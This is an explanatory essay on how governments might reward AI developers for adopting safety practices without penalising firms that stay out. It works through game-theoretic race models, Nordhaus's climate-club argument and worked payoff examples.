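# Rewarding AI safety practice without penalising firms that stay out

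## What reward schemes for AI safety are, and what it means to stay out

A reward scheme for AI safety is a voluntary public programme that gives a benefit to firms that adopt a stated safety practice. The practice might be an outside audit, a set of tests before release, or prompt reporting of accidents. The benefit might be a tax credit, protection from some lawsuits, an advantage in government purchasing, or a public honour. Firms that join are participants, and eligible firms that do not are non-participants. A scheme with no sanction for staying out is a reward-only scheme, commonly called "carrots-only".

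### Why a developer may spend too little on safety

Suppose a developer could run a $10 million testing programme before it releases a model. The tests would spare the firm an expected $4 million in lawsuits, repairs and lost customers, and everyone else an expected $20 million in harm. Testing would leave society as a whole $14 million better off but the firm $6 million worse off, so the firm skips the tests, even if it is neither reckless nor ill-informed. Economists call the $20 million an externality, meaning a cost of the firm's decision that falls on other people.

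*Racing to Safety* (2026), by the law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, applies this reasoning to AI laboratories. The laboratories keep the gains from powerful systems, while the public bears the most serious "tail risks", meaning unlikely but very large harms such as systemic failures, malicious use and loss of human control. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that spending on capability is tens to hundreds of times spending on safety. Their argument rests on who bears the harm, since the spending ratio proves little by itself when nobody knows what the right ratio would be.

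Competition widens the gap, because a laboratory that publishes a new safety technique pays for the research while its rivals copy the result for free. A laboratory that slows down to test may also lose its lead. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (2025), Wildeford describes this as a prisoner's dilemma in which all firms would do better if they all took care, but each gains by cutting corners while the others are careful.

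### Mandates, bare promises and rewards

A mandate makes the practice compulsory, with legal consequences for firms that don't comply. One current example is a draft federal bill that the AI developer Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would require the largest developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

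A firm makes a bare voluntary promise when it announces what it will do and the government neither compels nor rewards it. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026). Such promises have some force because a firm that publicly breaks one may suffer for it. But Wildeford points out that a firm can withdraw whenever it likes, often with few consequences. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or surveillance and dropped the promise in 2025.

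A reward scheme falls between these. The government sets a condition and rewards firms that meet it, so firms have a reason beyond reputation to join and lose something if they back out.

The label "voluntary" does not always settle which of these a firm is facing, so it is safer to look at what happens to a firm that refuses. An executive order of June 2026 favoured voluntary cooperation and disclaimed any authority to license AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December the White House's AI task force, the SI Force, had given frontier developers (those building the most advanced models) until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. It also describes a bill requiring approval before release as in effect formalising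 what the administration already does. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary too, but firms can use it to show compliance with a binding law.

### What the reward can be

Financial rewards lower the cost of safety practices. The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 gave American drug companies a tax credit for research on rare diseases, and some scholars want a similar credit for safety research at AI laboratories.

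Legal protection, known as a safe harbour, limits a firm's liability if the firm meets stated conditions. For example, the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects businesses that share data about cyberattacks with federal agencies. The law expires in December 2026 unless Congress renews it, and DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* that 35 industry groups have asked for an extension. A firm deciding whether to rely on a reward has to consider how long the reward will last.

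A purchasing preference gives participants priority for government contracts. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes an "AI Safety Charter" that would combine such a preference with faster security clearances and access to government datasets.

Recognition is the cheapest reward. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, for example, gives worksites in its Voluntary Protection Programs a flag to fly and a listing on its website.

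### The constraint on the design

The scheme should improve safety practice without making a firm that declines to join worse off than its baseline, which is the position it would be in if the scheme did not exist.

For the developer with the $10 million testing programme, a $7 million reward turns a $6 million loss into a $1 million gain, so it tests. If it declines anyway, it has the same money and the same legal duties as before. A $7 million fine for releasing an untested model would also persuade it to test, since it would lose $6 million by testing and $7 million by not testing. But the fine leaves the firm below its baseline whether or not it tests.

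Baselines are harder to identify in real cases. In November 2026 the SI Force urged federal agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays a think tank's newsletter. On its face this is a proposal for a reward scheme, with reporting as the practice and leniency as the benefit. But a month earlier the same task force had warned AI developers that they must report and fix security incidents or face unspecified consequences, according to a Bloomberg account that Shorouk News relayed in Arabic in *US Recommendation to AI Companies on Reporting Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026). A developer that doesn't report is worse off than it was before the warning but no worse off than it was the day after, so whoever drafts such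 a scheme has to specify the baseline date.

The accounts also differ on who would benefit. Bloomberg reports that the relief would encourage AI companies to come forward. Channel NewsAsia's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) describes an effort to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, report attacks without legal fear. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* (2026), stresses leniency for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. The difference matters for AI safety because relief for a hospital that suffers an attack gives the developer of the AI model used in the attack no new reason to be careful. The task force has only made a recommendation, which the agencies would still have to act on.

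Competition also complicates the baseline. Arbel suggests a tax credit for customers who buy certified AI services, worth perhaps 10% of the price. An uncertified seller would pay no fine, but its certified rivals would become cheaper for customers.

### The case for rewards

Arbel, who teaches law at the University of Alabama, makes the fullest recent case for positive incentives, which he calls "catalytic regulation". His first argument is political. When he wrote in April 2026, federal policy treated AI as a race with China, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing barriers to innovation. A tax credit imposes no compliance cost on a firm that does not want it, and senators can vote for one without having to defend restricting an American company.

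This argument has weakened since April. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Members of both parties now support compulsory safety frameworks for frontier developers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Hashim and colleagues count three serious federal bills, each of which would let the government block dangerous models. None is law yet, the new majorities fall well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, and most of the strongest bill would take effect only after 18 months. Rewards may still be easier to pass, but Congress is no longer discussing only rewards. States can also act on their own. California's SB 813, which sets up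 a voluntary framework for independent assessment of AI systems, takes effect on 1 January, as Sen. Jerry McNerney's office announced in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

Uncertainty about what works is the stronger argument. Arbel lists some practices that already look sensible, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). But scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, so a laboratory can appear to have made a model safer when it has only made it more capable. A legislature that mandates today's best guess may bind a whole industry to the wrong practice. Wildeford adds that lawmakers can learn from a voluntary trial before they legislate, much as early airlines adopted safety practices that later became federal rules.

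A reward scheme also has this problem, because somebody needs a standard to decide which research earns the credit or which system earns the certificate. Mistakes have different consequences, though, because a badly chosen reward wastes public money and misdirects the firms that took it but leaves the rest free to try something else. Arbel would start with common-sense requirements and revise them once or twice a year.

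The third reason is that a standard may not fit every firm's product. A standard written for chatbots that run on their makers' own servers might require the makers to monitor use and cut off abusers. A company that lets anyone download its model cannot do that, and it may be pointless for a company whose model only predicts the shapes of proteins. Under a reward scheme, both companies can decline to take part and keep operating. However, a mandate can also deal with poor fit by narrowing its scope. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's framework would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

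Arbel also hopes that rewards will change the culture inside laboratories, where engineers make many choices that no regulator sees. His historical examples only partly support this, because they show firms moving ahead of the rules without a government reward. Volvo fitted the three-point seat belt in 1959, nine years before federal law required seat belts in new cars, and the nuclear industry set up its own safety institute after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Car makers that did not follow Volvo eventually had to fit seat belts by law.

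He also claims that these measures have "little downside", but a theoretical model gives some reason to doubt this. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen and two co-authors (2023) find that subsidising a developer much more safety-conscious than its rivals often improves safety, but that subsidising one only somewhat more safety-conscious can often be harmful. The effect of a subsidy may therefore depend on which firms take it, and a scheme open to any firm does not control that.

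### The firms that stay out

Arbel concedes that positive incentives alone may not bring every firm up to a high standard. The firms that stay out are unlikely to be a random sample, because joining costs least for a developer that already does most of what the scheme requires. A $7 million reward would persuade a firm that would otherwise lose $6 million by joining, but not one that would lose $50 million by delaying a release. The firms with the most to lose from delay may well be the leading developers.

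The number of participants can therefore be misleading. If nine out of ten developers join but the tenth accounts for 60% of the expected harm, participation is 90% while coverage, the share of total expected harm that comes from participants, is only 40%. Because the worst AI failures might be irreversible, one firm outside the scheme could matter more than all the firms inside it.

Arbel has partial answers. The orphan drug credit went to companies that were already rich, and in his view it worked by changing how they spent additional money. A safety credit could likewise help safety staff at a wealthy laboratory argue successfully for engineers or computing power. His customer credit would reach foreign developers that want American buyers. Neither answer covers a laboratory whose leaders have no interest in the reward, or a developer that gives its model away and has no sales to protect.

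His fallback is the courts. If rewards make a practice common, judges may come to treat it as part of the "reasonable care" that negligence law requires, and a firm could then lose a lawsuit for ignoring it. Both Arbel and Wildeford count this as an advantage, but it is hard to reconcile with the constraint above, because the scheme was supposed to leave non-participants alone and would make them worse off. The wider tax plan also went beyond rewards, as Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would recapture tax benefits from "unsafe developers" and spend the money on public safety work.

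### The order of the decisions

A designer's choices depend on one another, so the order matters.

1. Name the harm and the practice that should reduce it. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, warn that the harms AI imposes on outsiders differ, and that a tax measure has to match the one it targets.
2. Decide whether staying out should carry any penalty. A designer who expects the most dangerous firms to decline may want one, and that changes every later step.
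3. Fix the baseline, including its date, and say which losses count against it. Without this nobody can check whether the scheme has kept its promise to non-participants.
4. Choose the reward and set its size, by estimating how far short of joining the important firms are.
5. Write the protection for non-participants into the legal text, then look at how regulators, government buyers and insurers are likely to use a list of who joined.
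6. Settle how to measure the results before the first firm joins, since records of what firms did without the reward are hard to reconstruct later.
7. Estimate how much of the harm lies with firms that will never join, and decide which other laws should deal with it.

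## Deciding whether to penalise firms that stay out

Firms that stay out of a reward scheme may be the most dangerous ones, which is a reason to penalise them. The most developed argument against doing so comes from a mathematical model of an AI race in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021). In the model, punishing every developer that takes risks can leave all the developers worse off, while punishing only those that broke a pledge to be careful avoids this.

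Pledging in the model resembles joining a reward scheme, except that no government pays for it. The benefit of pledging is that other pledgers hold back too.

### How the race works

Two developers compete to be the first to dominate a market with AI. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions or ignores them. A safe developer pays a cost c and moves forward one step. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves s steps, where s is greater than 1. The first to complete W steps wins a prize B, which the developers split if they tie. In every round they also share a smaller market benefit b in proportion to their speeds. A developer that always ignores safety has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

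Han and colleagues mostly set s = 1.5, W = 100, B = 10,000, b = 4 and c = 1. From the market alone, two safe developers each earn b/2 − c = 1 per round, and two unsafe developers each earn b/2 = 2. If only one is safe, it earns b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 and its rival earns sb/(s + 1) = 2.4. These payoffs are tiny next to the prize, which is worth 100 per round over a 100-round race, so the calculations below omit them.

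The table gives a developer's average payoff per round when the probability of disaster is 60%.

| The developer's choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | B/2W = 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe | (1 − p)sB/W = 60 | (1 − p)sB/2W = 30 |

An unsafe developer always wins against a safe one. It finishes in 67 rounds, which makes the prize worth 150 per round, and has a 40% chance of keeping the prize, so its expected payoff is 60 per round. A developer does better by being unsafe whether its rival is safe (60 rather than 50) or unsafe (30 rather than 0). But if both are unsafe, each gets 30, less than the 50 each would get if both were safe.

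### The two thresholds

Whether the developers have this problem depends on p. One threshold marks where they would be better off if both were safe. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when

B/2W > (1 − p)sB/2W, which simplifies to p > 1 − 1/s.

With s = 1.5, the threshold is 1 − 1/1.5, or about 0.33. If the risk of disaster is below about 33%, the developers earn more if both ignore safety.

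The other threshold marks where safe behaviour would spread without any intervention. Han and colleagues simulate 100 developers that meet in pairs, tend to copy whoever earns more, and occasionally try something at random. In a large population, safety is the more likely of the two to take over if it earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals:

B/2W + 0 > (1 − p)(sB/W + sB/2W), which simplifies to p > 1 − 1/(3s).

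With s = 1.5, this comes to 1 − 1/4.5, or about 0.78. Above 78%, the danger to a developer's own earnings is enough to make it careful. Between 33% and 78%, developers would all gain from safety but tend to abandon it. This "dilemma zone" is the only range where intervention is warranted under the model.

More competitors make the dilemma zone larger. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which presents the original version of the race, also covers races between several teams. With five teams, the lower threshold stays at 0.33 and the upper one rises to 0.94, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins.

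The lower threshold depends on a debatable choice to average payoffs per round, which means a developer that wins the same prize in two-thirds of the time counts as earning 50% more. If we instead add up each developer's earnings, two unsafe developers share the same prize as two safe ones but risk losing it. The lower threshold then falls almost to zero, while the upper one falls only to about 0.67. So the claim that developers should ignore safety at low risk depends on speed being very valuable in itself. It may be, for example if the winner can start another profitable race at once or if an AI system brings forward a medical treatment, but a designer would have to argue for that.

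### Why punishing all unsafe development overshoots

Suppose a safe developer can slow an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share research with it. In one of Han and colleagues' main cases, punishment cuts the unsafe developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's own speed from 1 to 0.7. The punisher is now faster and wins the prize, so the unsafe developer no longer gains by ignoring safety.

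Punishment is useful when the risk is 60%. When the risk is 10%, two unsafe developers would each earn 0.9 × 75 = 67.5, and punishment pushes them towards safe development, which earns them 50. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. A regulator could avoid this by punishing only when the risk exceeds 33%, but it would have to know the risk and the speed advantage early, when there is little data about either.

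### Punishing only broken pledges

Han and colleagues' solution is to let each developer decide whether to pledge. A pledge takes effect only if both developers in a race make it, and a developer that never pledged faces no punishment for being unsafe. They compare five strategies, which have plainer names here than in the paper:

| Strategy | Pledges? | If both have pledged | If there is no joint pledge |
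|---|---|---|---|
| Pledger | Yes | Safe | Unsafe |
| Punishing pledger | Yes | Safe, and punishes a cheat | Unsafe |
| Cheat | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Careful outsider | No | Does not arise | Safe |
| Risky outsider | No | Does not arise | Unsafe |

At 10% risk, risky outsiders come to dominate. An outsider earns 67.5 when it meets a pledger, because both ignore safety, while two pledgers that meet earn 50 each. Nobody punishes the outsider, so there is no deterrent to the fast development favoured in the model at this level of risk.

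At 60% risk, two pledgers racing each other still earn 50 each, while a pledger and a risky outsider earn 30 each, so pledging spreads. Punishment is still necessary for firms that pledge and then cheat, because a cheat that escaped it would earn 60 against an honest pledger. When punishment is costly and not very effective, some cheats survive.

The results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing. Han (2022) compares the three regimes in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*. Punishing all unsafe development and punishing only broken pledges both reduce unsafe development in the dilemma zone, but only the second leaves low-risk development alone.

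This seems to be a reason for designers of a reward scheme to leave non-participants alone and punish only participants that break their promises, which a later section discusses. However, the result depends on how pledgers treat outsiders.

### Outsiders still pay a price

Pledgers in the model drop their own safety precautions when they face a developer that has not pledged. This penalises the outsider even though no authority fines it. At 60% risk, a risky outsider would earn 60 against a rival that stayed safe, but it earns 30 against a pledger, because the pledger races too.

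That response makes pledging work in the dilemma zone. If pledgers stayed safe whoever they faced, a risky outsider would earn 60 against a pledger and 30 against another outsider, while a pledger would earn 50 against another pledger and 0 against a risky outsider. Risky outsiders would then take over at any risk up to 78%, just as if nobody could pledge.

Han and colleagues partly test this. In a version mentioned in a footnote, some players stay safe whether or not there is a pledge, and the safety results are similar. The appendix captions identify these players as the cheats, which is probably a slip for ordinary pledgers. But according to one caption, punishing pledgers still play unsafe when there is no joint pledge, so staying out still carries a penalty. The paper does not report a case in which every pledger stays safe.

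Whether the pledging system penalises outsiders depends on the baseline. If everyone would have raced without it, the risky outsider would have earned 30 anyway, so it has lost nothing. The careful outsider has a stronger complaint. It follows every precaution, but because it hasn't signed, pledgers race against it and take the whole prize, including the 50 it would have earned against a safe rival. A real scheme could similarly harm a company that tests its models thoroughly but doesn't want to join, for example because the scheme's paperwork doesn't fit its product.

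The payoffs printed by Han and colleagues suggest that careful outsiders do not dominate when the risk is very high, although the paper reports that they do. At 90% risk, in an even mix of careful outsiders and punishing pledgers, a careful outsider earns 25 on average, while a punishing pledger earns 32.5 before any cost of pledging. Each strategy produces safe development among firms that follow it, so the paper's main conclusion still holds, but the paper is weak evidence that firms outside a scheme would do well.

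It also seems unlikely that a real laboratory would stop its safety testing because one competitor hasn't joined the pledge. In an industry with many developers, at least one will nearly always be outside it. Han and colleagues study only pledges between two developers and leave larger groups to future work.

### Harm to people outside the race

In the model so far, a disaster harms only the developer that causes it. In the original race paper, Han and colleagues also consider disasters that take away a safe rival's earnings, and find that including them changes neither threshold when the race is short. But they never count harm to anyone outside the race. The model's recommendation of unsafe development at low risk is therefore based only on what is best for the developers.

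A simple extension shows how much this matters. It is an illustration, and does not appear in any of the papers. Suppose a disaster also harms other people by h times the value of the prize. Two safe developers together produce B/W per round. Two unsafe developers produce sB/W if there is no disaster, and cause harm of h × sB/W if there is one. Safety is better for society as a whole when

B/W > (1 − p)sB/W − p × h × sB/W, which simplifies to p > (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h).

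With s = 1.5 the lower threshold changes as follows:

| Harm to others, as a multiple of the prize (h) | Risk above which society prefers safety |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 4 | 7% |
| 9 | 3% |

The upper threshold stays at 78%, because developers that don't bear the harm have no reason to change their behaviour. With h = 4, the zone where society needs safety but doesn't get it runs from 7% to 78%.

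At a risk of 20%, two unsafe developers expect 60 each and two safe ones get 50 each, so both would rather be unsafe and neither would pledge. With h = 4, the expected harm to everyone else is 0.2 × 4 × 150 = 120 per round, which cancels the developers' combined gain of 120. The net benefit to society is therefore zero, compared with 100 if both developers were safe.

This weakens the case for leaving alone firms that stay out. Voluntary pledging avoids over-regulation because developers stay out when ignoring safety is profitable, but ignoring safety becomes profitable for developers long before it benefits society. The larger the harm to others, the more often the firms that stay out are the ones a regulator should worry about. The model's lower threshold is therefore a poor guide to when a government should leave developers alone, though this doesn't show that a penalty is the right remedy,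 since a large enough reward could also change the firms' choice.

The calculations above assume a short race with a large prize. In a very long race, the income from each round matters more than the prize, and Han and colleagues find that the dilemma can reverse, so that developers are too careful and a regulator should encourage risk. This conclusion also leaves out harm to others.

### Rewards compared with punishments

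*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020; published in PLOS ONE in 2021), by the same four researchers, compares the two kinds of incentive directly. In the paper, a safe developer can either slow down an unsafe rival or speed up a safe one, for example by sharing staff or knowledge. Either action slows the developer that takes it.

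A strong punishment works even when it slows the punisher as much as the target. If it stops both completely, punishers outcompete unsafe developers everywhere above the 33% threshold, because unsafe developers can no longer win and punishers never have to punish each other.

Rewards have to be more efficient than that. If a reward adds g to a safe rival's speed and takes k from the giver's, developers that give rewards outcompete unsafe ones when

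p > 1 − (1 + g − k)/(3s).

If g and k are equal, the reward leaves the threshold at 78%. If g = 3 and k = 1.5, the threshold falls to 44%. Even then, developers that give rewards remain rare, because a safe developer that accepts rewards but gives none always does better. The developers that give rewards mainly help other safe developers spread.

In the dilemma zone, punishment therefore usually does at least as well as reward, except when the reward is both costly to give and highly effective. When the risk is below 33%, rewards do better because they don't suppress fast development, whereas efficient punishments do. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are "the safer choice" when nobody knows the level of risk, and that penalties may be better when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

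"Safer" here means less likely to hold back useful innovation, not less likely to end in disaster. If harm to others lowers the threshold to 7%, a regulator that relies on rewards because the risk is uncertain may be making the more dangerous mistake. The comparison is also of little use for judging tax credits. Competitors in the model slow themselves down by giving rewards, which is why so few give them, and a government wouldn't have that disadvantage.

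### Newer models and an experiment

Work from 2025 and 2026 gives some support to both sides. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general AI model and another that adapts it for a particular use. If a regulator sets only a weak minimum standard for the second company, the first may cut its spending on safety and leave the second to meet the standard. In one set of examples, this makes the final product less safe than it would be with no regulation. Other minimum standards make the product safer and both companies richer, because each can rely on the other to do its part. In this model, compulsion can backfire when the standard is too weak, whereas Han and colleagues worry about punishment that is too strong.

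*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) responds to a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up. In its model, two firms continuously choose a speed between a full pause and a full race, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Racing can remain an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by slowing down alone, even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can. Better safety research alone may therefore not end a race, and it may still be necessary to change the firms' incentives with a reward or a penalty.

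*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race by having 338 participants play a similar game in pairs. Unsafe choices moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1, but raised the chance of losing everything, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that people facing a 90% maximum would play more safely than people facing 60%, but found no significant difference. They had also predicted that people's general attitude to risk would explain their choices, but this prediction failed too.

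After their main predictions failed, they looked for other patterns. Players were more likely to be unsafe after their opponent had been unsafe, and players who were behind tended to take more risks than players who were ahead. If companies behave similarly, a penalty that slows a developer down without forcing it to be careful could make it more reckless, and pledgers that drop their precautions when competing with outsiders could provoke more of the unsafe behaviour they are responding to. This evidence is weak because the researchers had not predicted these patterns, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has since tested the game on language models, whose strategies were more extreme than people's, and extended it to more than two players. Neither people nor language models playing a game are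 good evidence of how a company with a board, investors and lawyers would behave.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, points out that existing models also largely assume a winner-takes-all race. If several developers can sell similar products profitably, a firm loses less by coming second, and so loses less by being careful.

### Other ways a penalty can backfire

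The race models leave out several problems that a real penalty could cause.

If the penalty for staying out exceeds what a country's market is worth to a developer, the developer does better by leaving. If a model earns $30 million a year in a small country and joining the scheme would cost $50 million a year, no annual penalty will make the developer join. Its departure may not protect the country much, since determined users can reach the model through another country and some harms, such as an engineered disease, cross borders. There is evidence that technology companies will withdraw services in response to a law. Meta stopped showing news to Canadian users in 2023 rather than pay publishers under Canada's Online News Act. That law imposed a duty to pay, though, and a penalty for staying out of a safety scheme might be much cheaper to accept.

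Other firms may join in name only. A reward attracts firms that expect to gain from doing the work, but a penalty also brings in firms that only want to avoid it. In Han and colleagues' model, cheats appear when punishment for breaking a pledge is inefficient. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members of Responsible Care, a programme American chemical companies set up after the 1984 Bhopal disaster, improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. Responsible Care had no effective way to discipline its members at the time, and a penalty for staying out would have increased its membership without fixing that.

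Penalising firms that stay out may give large firms an advantage over small ones. A $5 million audit costs 0.05% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in sales, but half of revenue for one with $10 million. Han and colleagues mention this danger, but they can't test it because all the developers in their model are the same size. Evidence from privacy law suggests the concern is reasonable. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors in the week after the EU's data protection regulation took effect. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. A penalty could exempt small firms, although a small firm can still build a dangerous model. Rewards can also favour large firms if small ones can't afford to qualify.

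Finally, a penalty may drive out a better safety practice. If a laboratory detects dangerous behaviour with its own method and the scheme recognises only a standard test, the laboratory must pay for both, abandon its own method or accept the penalty. This fits Arbel's concern that nobody yet knows which practices work best, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the other three. The race models provide no evidence because they include only one kind of safe behaviour, and the loss of a method that nobody went on to develop is difficult to measure. A scheme could reduce the problem by accepting any method that an independent assessor judges to be as good as the standard test, if assessors can make that judgement.

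These problems get worse as the penalty grows, but a penalty could still do more good than harm. A government might accept some loss of competition, for example, if the penalty prevented a catastrophe.

### The case for a penalty: Nordhaus's climate clubs

The economist William Nordhaus made the best-known argument for penalising outsiders in *Climate Clubs* (2015), which is about countries and climate change. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost, but most of the benefit goes to other countries, so each country would like the others to cut emissions while it stays out. Nordhaus thought this explained why voluntary agreements such as the Kyoto Protocol had achieved so little.

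He proposed a club whose members would each keep their domestic carbon price at or above an agreed level. Members would also charge a flat percentage tariff on all imports from countries outside the club, regardless of how much carbon each product had caused. The tariff would give outsiders a reason to join, and members would have a reason to impose it because a moderate tariff can benefit the country that imposes it.

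Nordhaus simulated the choices of 15 regions, with tariffs from zero to 10% and carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 per ton of carbon dioxide. Without a tariff, the only stable coalitions did little to cut emissions. With carbon prices of up to about $50, modest tariffs could hold together a large coalition that made substantial cuts. At $100, even a 10% tariff was too small to attract broad participation.

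Nordhaus's argument about climate agreements is a serious challenge to a reward-only scheme. AI safety has the same problem as climate policy, because a careful developer pays for precautions that mostly protect other people. A developer that stays out of a safety scheme still benefits from those precautions, just as a country outside a climate agreement still gets cleaner air. AI may be worse in one respect, because that developer may also overtake the rivals that slowed down. If Nordhaus is right about countries, a scheme without penalties might attract mainly developers that would have to change very little.

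### Does the argument apply to firms?

Nordhaus needed tariffs because no world government can order a country to cut its emissions. A national government can give orders to the companies within its borders, so if it is confident that every developer should run a test, it can pass a law that requires the test, defines who must comply and gives them a right of appeal. A penalty for staying out of a "voluntary" scheme would do much the same with fewer of those protections. His argument applies better to foreign developers, or to an agreement between governments, because a country can control access to its own market but not what happens in a laboratory abroad.

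AI safety is also harder to measure than carbon emissions. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so members of a climate club can agree on a price and check that everyone charges it. AI safety has no similar unit, so a penalty for staying out is more likely to enforce the wrong standard.

Rewards cannot get every firm to adopt a safety practice at an acceptable price, and a government with strong evidence of severe harm to outsiders shouldn't have to wait for the most dangerous developer to volunteer. The argument for a penalty is strongest when the harm to outsiders is large, the practice is known to reduce it, and the developer can't afford to leave the market, though these conditions would also support an ordinary mandate.

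Nordhaus's $100 case also suggests that a penalty can be too small to work. The developer from the previous section would lose $50 million by delaying a release, so a $10 million penalty wouldn't persuade it to join. It would pay the penalty and release the model on schedule, which would leave it $10 million below its baseline and the public no safer. With no reward on offer, only a penalty of more than $50 million would change its decision, and if the government's market is small, the developer may leave instead.

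## Telling a withheld reward from a penalty

A firm that stays out of a reward scheme can lose money even if nobody fines it. A designer who has promised not to penalise firms that stay out therefore needs a way to tell such a loss from a reward the firm didn't collect.

### Three tests

The claim that a scheme doesn't penalise staying out could mean any of these:

1. No official sanction attaches to staying out. The government imposes no fine, extra fee, licence restriction or new legal duty on non-participants.
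2. A non-participant is no worse off than at its baseline.
3. A non-participant is as well off as it would be if it joined.

No effective reward can pass the third test. With a $7 million reward, the developer from the first section is $1 million better off inside the scheme than outside. If it did just as well outside, it would have no reason to join. A firm that would lose $50 million by joining is still better off outside, but the reward has to fail the third test for every firm that joins because of it, so only the first two tests can serve as design constraints.

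Anyone can apply the first test by reading the legal text, but the second requires estimating how the firm would have done without the scheme. A scheme can pass either test and fail the other. The table shows how all three apply if the developer that would lose $6 million by testing stays out.

| Scheme | No sanction for staying out? | No worse off than baseline? | As well off as if it joined? |
|---|---|---|---|
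| $7 million from general taxation for joining | Yes | Yes | No |
| $7 million fine for staying out | No | No | No |
| $10 million grant to every developer, with an $8 million charge for staying out | No | Yes | No |
| $10 million levy on every developer, shared among participants | Yes | No | No |
| $7 million grant to every developer, whether or not it joins | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The grant in the last row passes every test but achieves nothing. The grant combined with a charge is an example of what *Carrots vs. Sticks* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2017) calls a pre-compensated stick, a penalty that the government softens with a payment in advance. This combination leaves a non-participant $2 million above its baseline but still fines the firm for a choice that was supposed to be voluntary. A scheme that promises not to penalise staying out should pass both of the first two tests.

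Taking back a tax benefit from a participant that broke the conditions passes both tests, because it affects only a firm that joined. The next section covers these cases.

### Who pays for the reward

Suppose a government charges each of three AI developers a $10 million levy and divides the $30 million among those that join a safety scheme. Two join and receive $15 million each, so they gain $5 million before the cost of the safety work. The third stays out and receives nothing. All three pay the levy, so it isn't a sanction for staying out, but the third developer would have $10 million more if the scheme didn't exist.

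Now suppose the government abolishes the levy and pays each participant $15 million from general taxation. The gap between participants and the third developer is still $15 million, but the third developer loses nothing except a negligible share of the extra tax.

If the safety work costs each participant $12 million and would cost the third developer $20 million, the results are as follows:

| $ million | Levy | General taxation |
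|---|---|---|
| Participant: levy | −10 | 0 |
| Participant: reward | +15 | +15 |
| Participant: safety work | −12 | −12 |
| Participant: total | −7 | +3 |
| Non-participant: total | −10 | 0 |

Under either arrangement, a developer that left the scheme would be $3 million worse off, because it would give up $15 million to save $12 million. The levy doesn't affect this decision, since the developer pays it whether it stays or leaves.

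The incentives are not quite equal for the third developer. If it joined the levy scheme, three firms would share the $30 million and it would receive only $10 million. This matters only because there are so few firms. With 300 developers in the same proportions, one more participant would still receive about $14.9 million.

Profits differ much more, and that can change whether a developer stays in business. If the third developer normally makes $8 million a year and the levy is annual, it loses $2 million a year and may leave the market. A participant that normally makes $6 million may leave too, because even with the reward it would lose $1 million a year after paying for the levy and the safety work. If general taxation funded the reward instead, the third developer would make $8 million a year and the participant would make $9 million.

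A tax-funded reward can instead keep too many firms in business. *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks* (De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, 2013) describes this concern in research on pollution, where a subsidy for cleaner equipment may attract more polluters in the long run. If assessors sometimes approve careless firms by mistake, even firms that don't intend to do the safety work stand to gain by entering.

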